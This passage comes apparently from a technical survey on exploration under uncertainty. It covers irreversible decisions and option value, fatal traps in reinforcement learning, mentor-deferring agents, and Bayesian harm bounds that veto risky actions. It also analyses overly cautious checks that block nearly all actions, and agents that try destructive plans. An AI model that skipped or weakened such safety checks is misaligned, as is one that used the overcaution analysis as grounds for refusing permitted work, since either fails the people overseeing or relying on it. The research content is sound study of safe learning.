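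The condition fails if a drug can also have a benefit that is the same for everyone. The doctor may then come to believe that one drug is worse for every patient and stop prescribing it. An agent can't always know whether its cases are varied enough, so Bastani and colleagues designed a method called Greedy-First. It starts without exploration, tests whether its estimates are improving fast enough, and begins to explore only if they are not.

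The variety can also come from the agent's own situation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites a second result by den Boer and Zwart (2015), about a seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so the seller tries many prices anyway, and a slightly modified certainty-equivalent policy is enough.

### How much noise is enough

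Linear-quadratic control has decoys, as the room with *a* = 5/6 and *b* = 1/2 showed, but an agent can rule them out with a very crude form of exploration. Mania and colleagues add random noise to the certainty-equivalent actions. The remaining gap then no longer depends on a single fixed combination of *a* and *b*, so the agent can use the data to distinguish the two models.

The amount of noise involves a trade-off. By their analysis, noise with variance *v* leads to a total regret of roughly

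1/*v* + *Tv*

over *T* steps, leaving out constants. The first term is the cost of poor estimates and the second is the cost of the noise itself. The sum is smallest when *v* is 1/√*T*, where it equals 2√*T*. For 10,000 steps that means a variance of 0.01 and a regret of 200, while ten times more or less noise would bring the regret to 1,010.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no method can improve on the √*T* rate. Their proof takes one system and its best controller, and constructs nearby systems that behave identically under that controller. To tell these systems apart, an agent has to move away from the controller, which worsens its performance. They also proved that certainty equivalence with simple noise achieves the best possible dependence on the number of state variables and controls. The agent learns most of what it needs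 from ordinary disturbances, with no loss of performance, and the added noise has to supply only the rest.

These results still require an initial controller that stabilizes the real system, and they don't carry over to other problems. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general reinforcement learning, where success may depend on a long sequence of correct steps, exploring with undirected noise can take exponentially longer as the sequence grows.

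Pricing has a similar remedy. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) describes Keskin and Zeevi's 2014 rule. The seller charges the price that looks best unless it is too close to the average of past prices, in which case the seller moves the price away from that average by an amount proportional to *t*^(−1/4). The square of this step shrinks as 1/√*t*, the same rate as the variance of the noise in linear-quadratic control.

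Certainty equivalence does get stuck in a recent example, Mohammadi's own problem. A simulated online florist bids for advertising clicks and chooses discounts, but doesn't know how strongly clicks respond to its bids. Some customers arrive without advertising, so a florist that bids nothing still sells flowers but learns nothing about advertising. When its prior put only 2 per cent probability on the models in which clicks respond well to bids, the certainty-equivalent florist never bid and lost more than half of the attainable revenue in every season.

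As an alternative, Mohammadi tested posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one model at random from its posterior, acts as if that model were true, and later draws again. In the two-option example, such an agent would return to the new option a quarter of the time after one failure. With one draw per season, the florist took 50 seasons on average to place a first bid, as expected from a 2 per cent chance per draw. With a new draw in every period of the season, it took about three seasons.

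Mohammadi's main simulations did not start from such a pessimistic prior. Total regret over 500 seasons averaged $33.6 with a draw every period, $74.0 with certainty equivalence and $109.4 with one draw per season, so randomizing once per season was worse than not randomizing at all. In a strong market, the plan that looked best kept the florist bidding even without randomization, and certainty equivalence had lower regret than drawing every period ($11 against $25).

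## Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

An irreversible action removes later options for good, or makes them very hard to recover, so the agent loses the benefit of anything it later learns about those options. Clearing an old forest for a road is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of a file. A florist's decision to stop bidding for advertising is reversible, because the florist can start again next season.

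Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) worked out what this means for planning. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher studied development that would destroy a natural area whose future value is unknown. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values take irreversible steps more often than is optimal, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result.

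### A worked example

An agent is considering an irreversible step that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. It can take the step now, or it can wait, which costs 1 and reveals which result the step would have. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the agent waits, it will take the step only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

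A planner that uses average benefits treats the step as worth exactly 2, now or later, so it values waiting at 2 − 1 = 1 after subtracting 1 for the delay. A planner that uses the most probable model expects a certain gain of 10 if it acts now, or 9 if it waits.

| Planner | Acting now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates what it will learn | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| Uses average benefits | 2 | 1 | Act |
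| Uses the most probable model | 10 | 9 | Act |

The planner that uses average benefits misjudges only the value of waiting, because it leaves out what it will learn. Caution would not correct this, since a cautious planner leaves out the same thing and arrives at the same values, 2 and 1. The agent doesn't need to probe for this information, which will arrive anyway, and only has to take into account that it will know more later.

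The same error can make a planner give up too early. If the step succeeds with probability *p*, acting now is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 1. The agent should act at once if *p* is above 0.9, drop the step if *p* is below 0.1, and wait in between. The two planners that ignore learning never wait. They act if *p* is above 0.5 and otherwise drop the step, even though waiting is better when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5.

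A bigger prize is not in itself a reason to hurry. Waiting beats acting by 3 because it avoids a loss of 10 with probability 0.4 and costs 1. If the possible gain were 1,000 instead of 10, the difference would still be 3, provided that the delay still cost only 1. (In practice, delay often costs more when the prize is larger.)

### The proof

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short version of the argument, using a tract of wild land as the example. A planner can preserve or develop the land in each of two periods. Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the known benefits of preserving and developing it in the first period. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on an unknown θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows there.

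If the planner develops now, the expected total is

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Learning θ doesn't change this total, because the planner can no longer respond. If the planner preserves the land and learns θ before the second period, the expected total is

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A planner who works with expected values calculates instead

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

For every value of θ, the larger of the two benefits is at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as either average. The planner who uses expected values therefore values developing correctly, but may undervalue preserving and never overvalues it. Whenever this planner preserves the land, a planner who anticipates learning does too, but the second planner may also preserve land that the first would develop. Their totals for preserving are equal only if the same second-period choice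 is best for every value of θ.

The proof does not assume risk aversion, but it needs four conditions. Development must be irreversible, and the planner must learn something before the second decision. Developing the land must not affect what the planner learns. The choice must be all-or-nothing, or benefits must be proportional to the area developed, which makes an all-or-nothing choice best. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that replacing future benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have done it.

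### Quasi-option value

The difference between the two totals for preserving is the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the worked example it is 5 − 1 = 4. A planner that uses average benefits could reach the right decision by subtracting 4 from the value of the irreversible action, lowering it from 2 to −2. The agent should wait as long as waiting loses less than 4.

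Quasi-option value differs slightly from the value of information. Without the prospect of news, the agent in the example would act and expect 2. With it, the agent waits and expects 5, so the news is worth 3. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, which assumes that the agent waits whether or not news is expected, and that it is at least as large as the ordinary value of information. Fisher later argued that it equals the value of being able to postpone an investment, as Dixit and Pindyck define it, but his subtraction works only if the investor would also have waited without any prospect of learning. In the example the agent would have acted, so the option to postpone is worth 5 − 2 = 3, while the quasi-option value is 4.

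Fisher and Hanemann use partly invented numbers to estimate the quasi-option value of preserving the habitat of a real plant, a wild perennial relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to develop a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preservation brings any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing the land does, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. Although the expected future benefits of development are about four times as large, it should go ahead now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

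People seem to behave roughly as Henry predicted, taking a less irreversible position today when they expect more information. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory study in which subjects' choices strongly supported this prediction.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

A planner can often clear part of a forest, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the earlier conclusions then need to be modified. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general test. An agent chooses an amount *x*, receives some information, and then makes a second choice. Let J(*x*, π) be the best expected result from the second choice onwards, given *x* and the agent's posterior π. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J, meaning how much a little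 more *x* would be worth:

- If the slope is a convex function of π, better information raises the best *x*.
- If the slope is concave in π, better information lowers the best *x*.
- If it is neither, the direction depends on the details of the problem.

The condition works because better information spreads out the agent's possible posteriors without changing their average. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output, so a little more *x* becomes more valuable.

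In one of Epstein's examples, *x* is the area of farmland that a planner leaves unpaved. An extra unpaved hectare is useful later only if the planner then wants more farmland than remains. Its value is therefore the larger of zero and an amount that is linear in the posterior. This value is convex in the posterior, so a planner who expects better information paves less.

The prospect of learning more can also lead people to save less. In Epstein's model, a saver divides wealth between three periods and can't recover money once it is spent. The return on first-period savings is known, but the saver may or may not learn the return on second-period savings before deciding how much to save then. The effect of expecting to learn it depends on α, which measures both the saver's aversion to risk and the preference for steady spending. Suppose the known return just preserves the money, the unknown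 return is equally likely to quarter it or quadruple it, and the saver doesn't discount the future. If α is 0.5, the prospect of learning the return raises first-period saving from 71.9 to 73.8 per cent of wealth. If α is 2, the same prospect lowers first-period saving from 71.1 to 70.3 per cent. A saver who strongly prefers steady spending can use savings better with the information, and so needs to put less aside.

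Epstein's last example is a firm that must order its machines before it receives news about the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If the firm expects more informative news, it may order more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace them. Later writers took this and the savings example as evidence that the irreversibility effect often fails for graded choices.

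Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this reads too much into the examples. Conditions such as Epstein's are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold where they fail. Freixas and Laffont had used a numerical example to show that their own condition was necessary. Narain and colleagues changed one benefit function in that example, and the effect returned even though the condition still failed.

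They also argue that a small order of machines is not automatically the flexible choice for the firm, because it can neither buy nor sell machines later. They measure flexibility by the range of output that the firm can still choose by hiring more or fewer workers. When workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machines gives the widest range, and when they can't, a large stock does. In both cases, the prospect of learning shifts the firm's order towards the size that gives the wider range.

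The conclusion depends a good deal on this definition. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, interpret the mathematics almost the opposite way. They argue that learning favors first choices that make later mistakes more damaging, because a better-informed agent makes fewer mistakes. They think such choices look less flexible. The disagreement is partly about words, since a firm with a wide range of possible outputs can also lose more by choosing the wrong one.

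Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions: benefit functions with an unusual, wavy shape, and the saver who strongly prefers steady spending. Using simulations that separated this preference from risk aversion, they traced the failure to the preference for steady spending. A later version of their paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to an agent that has kept more flexibility. The value of any first choice with learning is its value without learning plus the value of the information, so if the value of the information rises with flexibility, learning moves the best choice toward more flexibility. For the saver with α = 2, information is worth less the more money there is to spend, so saving falls.

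### Steps that can be partly undone

The classical result also depends on the assumption that cleared forest can never be restored, while standing forest can be cleared later at no extra cost. Salanié and Treich replace this assumption with smooth adjustment costs, so that the agent can reverse a step at a cost that rises gradually. The effect of learning then becomes ambiguous, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest problem, where it depends on how the curvature of the cost function changes.

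Economists have argued most about the case of climate policy. In a standard model that Salanié and Treich discuss, damage depends on total emissions over two periods. If the benefit and damage functions are quadratic, the prospect of learning how much harm emissions cause leads to higher emissions in the first period.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are two periods, and emissions of *e* in either one bring a benefit of *e* − *e*²/2. The damage is θ/2 times the square of total emissions, where θ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A planner that will never learn θ emits 1/3 in each period. A planner that will learn θ before the second period emits 1/2 in the first, then 1 if emissions are harmless and 0 if they are harmful. It emits more at first because it can stop later, and in the harmful case it emits a total of 1/2 instead of 2/3. This reasoning depends on the planner being able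 to stop abruptly and on the damage not becoming permanent before the planner learns θ.

Whether learning calls for earlier prevention also depends on risk aversion. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that it does so only if a person's prudence, which measures how strongly risk makes them set resources aside, is more than twice their risk aversion. With the saver's type of preferences, this again requires α below 1.

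The case for waiting is therefore strong when a step is all-or-nothing and the agent can't undo it. When the agent can choose a smaller step or partly undo the step, the prospect of learning still matters, but the agent has to work out whether it favors more or less caution.

### When waiting is itself irreversible

Doing nothing can also remove options. If the opportunity in the worked example disappears with probability *q* during the delay, waiting is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 1. Waiting is still better than acting immediately when *q* is below one half.

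Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. If a small fire may be spreading through a warehouse, waiting for certainty may mean losing the whole building, while turning on the sprinklers would only wet some stock. Henry's proof then supports acting, because acting keeps later choices open.

In many decisions, both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as its benefits, for example when money is spent on single-use equipment like a fishing fleet. A government that delays pollution controls may lose an ecosystem, but if it acts early, it may waste the money it spends on equipment. The prospect of learning more gives each option some value, so the planner has to compare the two instead of assuming that delay is the safe choice.

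### When only acting brings information

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that new information arrives whatever the agent does. If waiting reveals nothing in the worked example, the quasi-option value is zero, waiting is worth only 1, and the planner that uses average benefits is right to act. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies a case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, and shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear.

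Splitting the commitment may be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the agent can first take a tenth of the step, which reveals whether the rest is good. This trial gains or loses 1, and the agent takes the other nine tenths only if the trial succeeds. With a 0.6 chance of success, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, more than waiting. With a chance of only 0.3, it is still worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, although the trial by itself loses 0.4 on average. This works only if the agent can survive a bad trial, and in some environments any untried action may be fatal.

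*An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) solves a continuous version of the problem. An investor doesn't know whether a project is good or bad, can increase the investment at any time but never reduce it, and gets clearer information as the investment grows. Under certain conditions on how fast the information improves, the best policy is to invest gradually. The investor adds more whenever the probability that the project is good reaches a new high above a threshold, and this threshold rises with the amount already invested.

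In one of their examples, the project breaks even on average when that probability is 50 per cent. An investor who kept learning at the starting rate regardless of how much they invested would wait until it reached about 74 per cent, then invest everything. The investor who learns by investing starts sooner, but doesn't invest the final amount until about 94 per cent. By then information is arriving quickly, so the investor loses little by waiting for more. Waiting is therefore most useful near the end and least useful at the beginning, when the investor has few ways to learn except by investing.

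For some rates of learning, the first investments should come while the project still has a negative expected value. Tolonen-Weckström (2026), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, found the same in a model where each purchase gives the investor access to a company's hidden records. With ten equal purchases and a large amount of hidden information, the thresholds for the first three are below the break-even point. The investor can't reverse these early purchases, and they are worthwhile only because they inform the larger decisions that follow.

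### Can better information make collapse more likely?

In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) challenges the assumption that it is good to know more before an irreversible choice. Kirk's model has several players who share a belief about a hidden state. If the belief falls below a threshold, they switch to an action that can cause permanent collapse, as when investors pull out of a struggling firm.

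Suppose a bank's depositors stay as long as they think it is more likely sound than not, and they now put the probability that it is sound at 0.6. If they learn nothing, they stay and the bank survives, but if they learn the truth, there is a 40 per cent chance that they find the bank unsound and destroy it by withdrawing their money. More precise information spreads out the beliefs they may end up with, and some of those beliefs fall below the 0.5 threshold for staying.

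The result is narrower than Kirk suggests. It considers only whether the bank survives, so it ignores what depositors save by leaving an unsound bank, and it holds their strategy fixed. It also fails for beliefs below the threshold, though Kirk states it for both sides. Depositors who put the probability that the bank is sound at 0.4 will withdraw anyway, and learning the truth would save the bank 40 per cent of the time. In Kirk's worked example of a collapse, the chance that a sound system collapses should go to 0 as the players' signals become exact, not to 1 as the paper states.

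An agent that decides alone and plans correctly can't expect to do worse by learning more, since it could always ignore what it learns. But partial information can lead a planner with a poor decision rule into an irreversible loss. Suppose the planner that acts on average benefits starts with a 0.45 estimate that the step in the worked example will succeed, so it doesn't act. Weak evidence then moves its estimate to 0.6 or 0.3, with equal probability. At 0.6 it acts immediately instead of giving up 1 to find out for certain. Its average result rises from 0 to 1, but its chance of permanently losing 10 rises from 0 to 20 per cent. An agent that waited for the decisive evidence would average 3.5 and never take that loss.

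## Environments with fatal mistakes

A trap is a situation from which no later action can restore good results, such as when a robot has driven off a cliff. Most guarantees about learning don't cover traps, because their proofs assume that an agent can recover from any mistake.

The assumption takes several forms. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with communicating environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on regret for agents that begin each episode in a freshly drawn state, so a bad episode can't affect the next one. Other results allow traps but compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position, so damage already done doesn't count.

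Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove a result of this last kind. Their agent has a finite list of possible environments. It picks the one in which it could get the most reward, follows the best plan for it, and removes it from the list if an observation contradicts it. When the environments are deterministic, the agent eventually acts optimally. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, and the list contains both arrangements. The agent opens the door that leads to reward under its first hypothesis. If that hypothesis is wrong, all the agent's later actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal.

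### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the two-door problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent opens the left door with probability *p*. Over *T* steps, it loses about (1 − *p*)*T* on average if Heaven is on the left and *pT* if Heaven is on the right. These losses add up to *T*, so at least one of them must be *T*/2 or more. A coin toss therefore gives the best worst-case result, but the agent's expected regret still grows in proportion to *T*. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing until it opens a door.

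Giving the agent a safe place to start doesn't help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which one action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other drops it into a trap that gives no reward. No learner can do well in both this environment and one where the two actions are swapped. A Bayesian agent can still choose the action it thinks is better, but how well it does depends on its prior, so it isn't guaranteed to do well in both.

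### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best obtainable from its current situation. This standard is weak enough that an agent stuck in a trap meets it. Yet they prove that, under one assumption, every asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1. An incapacitated agent is one that can never again reach destruction.

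Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. The assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that no way of acting in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any plan that a program could carry out, and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the plan in that situation *n* times and never again.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's next use, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate this environment too.
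3. Since the agent never tries the plan again, its experience is the same in both environments, and by No Heaven its value stays clearly below 1. But in the second environment it could have had a value of 1 each time the situation recurred. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting point. So the agent must try the plan infinitely often.
4. Now let the plan be one that destroys the agent with probability at least ε at each try. The chance of surviving *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, which goes to 0. If ε is 0.01, it is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and below 1 per cent after 500.

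The No Heaven assumption is mild for any realistic environment. The third step needs it because an agent that already had nearly perfect reward could ignore the reward available in the second environment. Even without the assumption, no asymptotically optimal agent known at the time would have been safe, since Cohen and colleagues found that all of them try everything anyway.

Other parts of the theorem deserve more suspicion. The second environment is absurd, and an agent whose prior excluded it could stop experimenting. Its guarantee would then cover fewer environments, but that seems a reasonable trade. The word "incapacitated" also covers some good outcomes. If successive tries carry a risk of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has an even chance of surviving forever, yet the theorem counts destruction as having become inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε.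 Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem also gives no time limit, so destruction could be a very long way off.

More exploration therefore doesn't always fix a planner that explores too little. Posterior sampling got the florist bidding again, and bonuses for optimistic models bring an agent back to options it has underrated. These methods work because the agent keeps returning to actions that look bad, but near a cliff, returning to such actions is what kills it. The theorem applies to posterior sampling, among other agents. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a related result for a more ordinary setting. In a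 class of environments that the paper specifies, any learner whose average regret vanishes and that changes its policy rarely enough must return to exploring infinitely often.

Rothschild showed that an agent that plans optimally under its own prior may stop experimenting. Such an agent can avoid this fate, but it gives up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while an untried one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and weights each step's reward at 90 per cent of the previous step's. Trying the new action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the probability that the date will ever come is only 1/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from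 the familiar action, so the agent stops trying permanently. It may miss the higher reward, but in a dangerous environment that risk is often worth taking.

### Exploring through a mentor

An agent has to learn about fatal traps without falling into them. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge, and the difficulty is conveying it to the agent. Several proposals convey it through a mentor who can choose an action for the agent.

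Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to the mentor. It has posteriors over environments and over the mentor's policy. It calculates how much it expects these beliefs to change if the mentor took over for periods of various lengths, and the larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so there is a limit to how much it can learn, and the probability of handing over falls to 0. By then it can predict the results of the mentor's policy and would switch to that policy if its own were doing worse, so in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor.

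Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

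Only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward with no more caution than any other planner that averages over its models. If it generalizes badly, it can enter a trap it was not trying to explore.

### Planning for the worst of the likely models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into planning. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models. To decide whether to consult the mentor, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers if the mentor's value in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value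 of zero.

This agent, too, does at least as well as its mentor in the limit and asks less and less often. It also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, provided that a program of limited complexity could recognize the event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

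The proof uses a doomsday model, which matches the true environment until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or calls the mentor.

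How high β has to be depends on the prior. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (*c*·*w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true environment and *c* is the doomsday model's prior as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, keeping this below 1 per cent takes a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor would raise *w* considerably.

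With a lower β, a pessimistic agent can be less careful than one that averages over its models. In the gamble from the first section, where the harmful model had a probability of 0.01, an agent with β = 0.95 keeps only the benign model and accepts, while the planner that averages declines. The pessimistic agent declines only when β is at least 0.99, because its set excludes the harmful model at any lower value.

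With a very high β, however, the agent avoids unprecedented events of every kind. The proof applies to the first cure of a disease as much as to the first disaster. The agent can still improve on its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. The agent also requires so much computation that nobody can run it as defined unless its set of models is very simple.

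### Learning which actions are safe

In the limit, Mentee and the pessimistic agent do as well as their mentors would from the situation the agents have reached, but neither has a bound on what it loses before then. Kosoy proved such a bound for another agent, measuring loss against the best possible policy. That agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It chooses actions by posterior sampling, but if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the chosen action, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

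The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some fixed probability of taking the best action. It can otherwise be quite poor. In Heaven or Hell, one delegation is enough, because the advisor's choice reveals the safe door. In general, each delegation gives the agent, on average, at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is right. The agent starts with a limited amount to learn, so it delegates only a limited number of times.

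For an agent that cares about roughly *H* future steps, total regret grows as *H*^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows as *H*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, if *H* is 10,000, the total regret is 1,000 and the agent delegates 10 times.

The bound on regret also grows faster than *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, *N*^(3/2) is 1,000, so even if every other constant were 1, the bound would be weaker than the trivial one until *H* passed a trillion steps. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise a remote possibility could make it delegate forever. It will occasionally discard the true hypothesis, and its safety check then no longer shows that an action is safe.

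### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states, so that the agent can encounter the same state again, but a real car never encounters exactly the same street scene twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states by assuming that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. For example, if a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action is probably right for a 3.1 mm spot.

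Their agent, which never needs to observe a reward, uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. If the agent has seen the mentor take the predicted action in a state close enough to the current one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the example. It also asks at random times to keep training the algorithm.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret by letting the mentor and the agent start from the same state and go their separate ways. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent Hell, the agent is charged for every step it spends there. By this stricter measure, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

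*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The average regret and the rate of asking therefore both go to 0, and Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states without resets or an assumption that the agent can always recover.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee when states have many dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it lets the agent ask questions on up to 3 per cent of a million steps if *n* is 1, 53 per cent if *n* is 10, and 93 per cent if *n* is 100. The mentor has to give a demonstration near every state the agent might reach, and the number of demonstrations needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a stock of earlier examples would help. Their agent must also recognize unfamiliar states without error, which no existing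 method can do.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A different approach is to check each action before the agent takes it and reject those that are too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a check could work when nobody knows the true probability of harm. They assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, but nobody knows which. A point estimate uses only the most credible hypothesis, and an average weights each hypothesis by its credibility. Either can miss a danger that the correct hypothesis predicts. The only safe course is to use the hypothesis that predicts the most harm, with some allowance for how credible it is.

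To turn this into a bound, they use the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. If the true theory has prior probability *w*, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ*w* is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ max over theories of (posterior × predicted probability of harm) / (δ*w*).

This follows because the maximum includes the true theory. The true theory's posterior is at least δ*w*, and dividing its term by that posterior gives at least the true probability of harm.

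The bound can be too loose to be useful because it divides by the product of *w* and δ, which is 0.0005 if *w* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If the agent is practically certain of a theory under which the risk is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.001/0.0005 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To certify a risk below 1 per cent, the posterior times the predicted harm would have to be below 0.000005 for every theory.

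Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which can't exceed 1. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ*w*, the true theory stays in this set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, so the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is a valid bound. But in this example, a theory needs only about 0.05 per cent of the probability to be able to block an action on its own. In the gamble, where the model that predicts harm has a probability of 1 per cent, the estimated risk is 0 under the most probable model, 1 per cent under the average and 100 per cent under the bound.

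More data may not remove the veto. If a theory in the pessimistic agent's set predicts that an action leads to disaster, its probability relative to the true theory stays the same until somebody tries that action, even after a million observations of other things. An agent that takes every such theory seriously never does anything new. Theories with the same structure drive an asymptotically optimal agent to try everything, except that they predict an imaginary paradise instead of a disaster.

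In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, with 1,024 possible theories about their rewards, and died if a reward exceeded a certain level. When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The check rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a check that used the average. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires an α below 0.00005, and there is no formal guarantee above 0.001. When α was large, the bound held much more often than was formally guaranteed, but it usually underestimated the risk of the really dangerous actions.

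A check on the agent's actions needs a strict risk limit even when it knows the true theory. With a check that knew the true theory but allowed any action with up to a 10 per cent risk of death, the agent still died often. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at every step has a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 steps.

Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness first among the problems they leave open, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might reduce it. A later guardrail from the same line of research, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), instead measures how much giving an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set amount. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent would raise the log-odds by about 0.7. A dangerous situation alone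 is therefore not enough to block an answer, but the comparison is only useful where abstaining is acceptable. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose using a harm estimator of this kind to screen the actions of other AI agents, and say that they are still building it.

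## Learned models: exploited errors and the use of several models

The agents in earlier sections compared a few actions or had a formula for the best one. An agent whose world model is a neural network usually has to search. It proposes many plans, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome. The search tends to select plans that the model overrates, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

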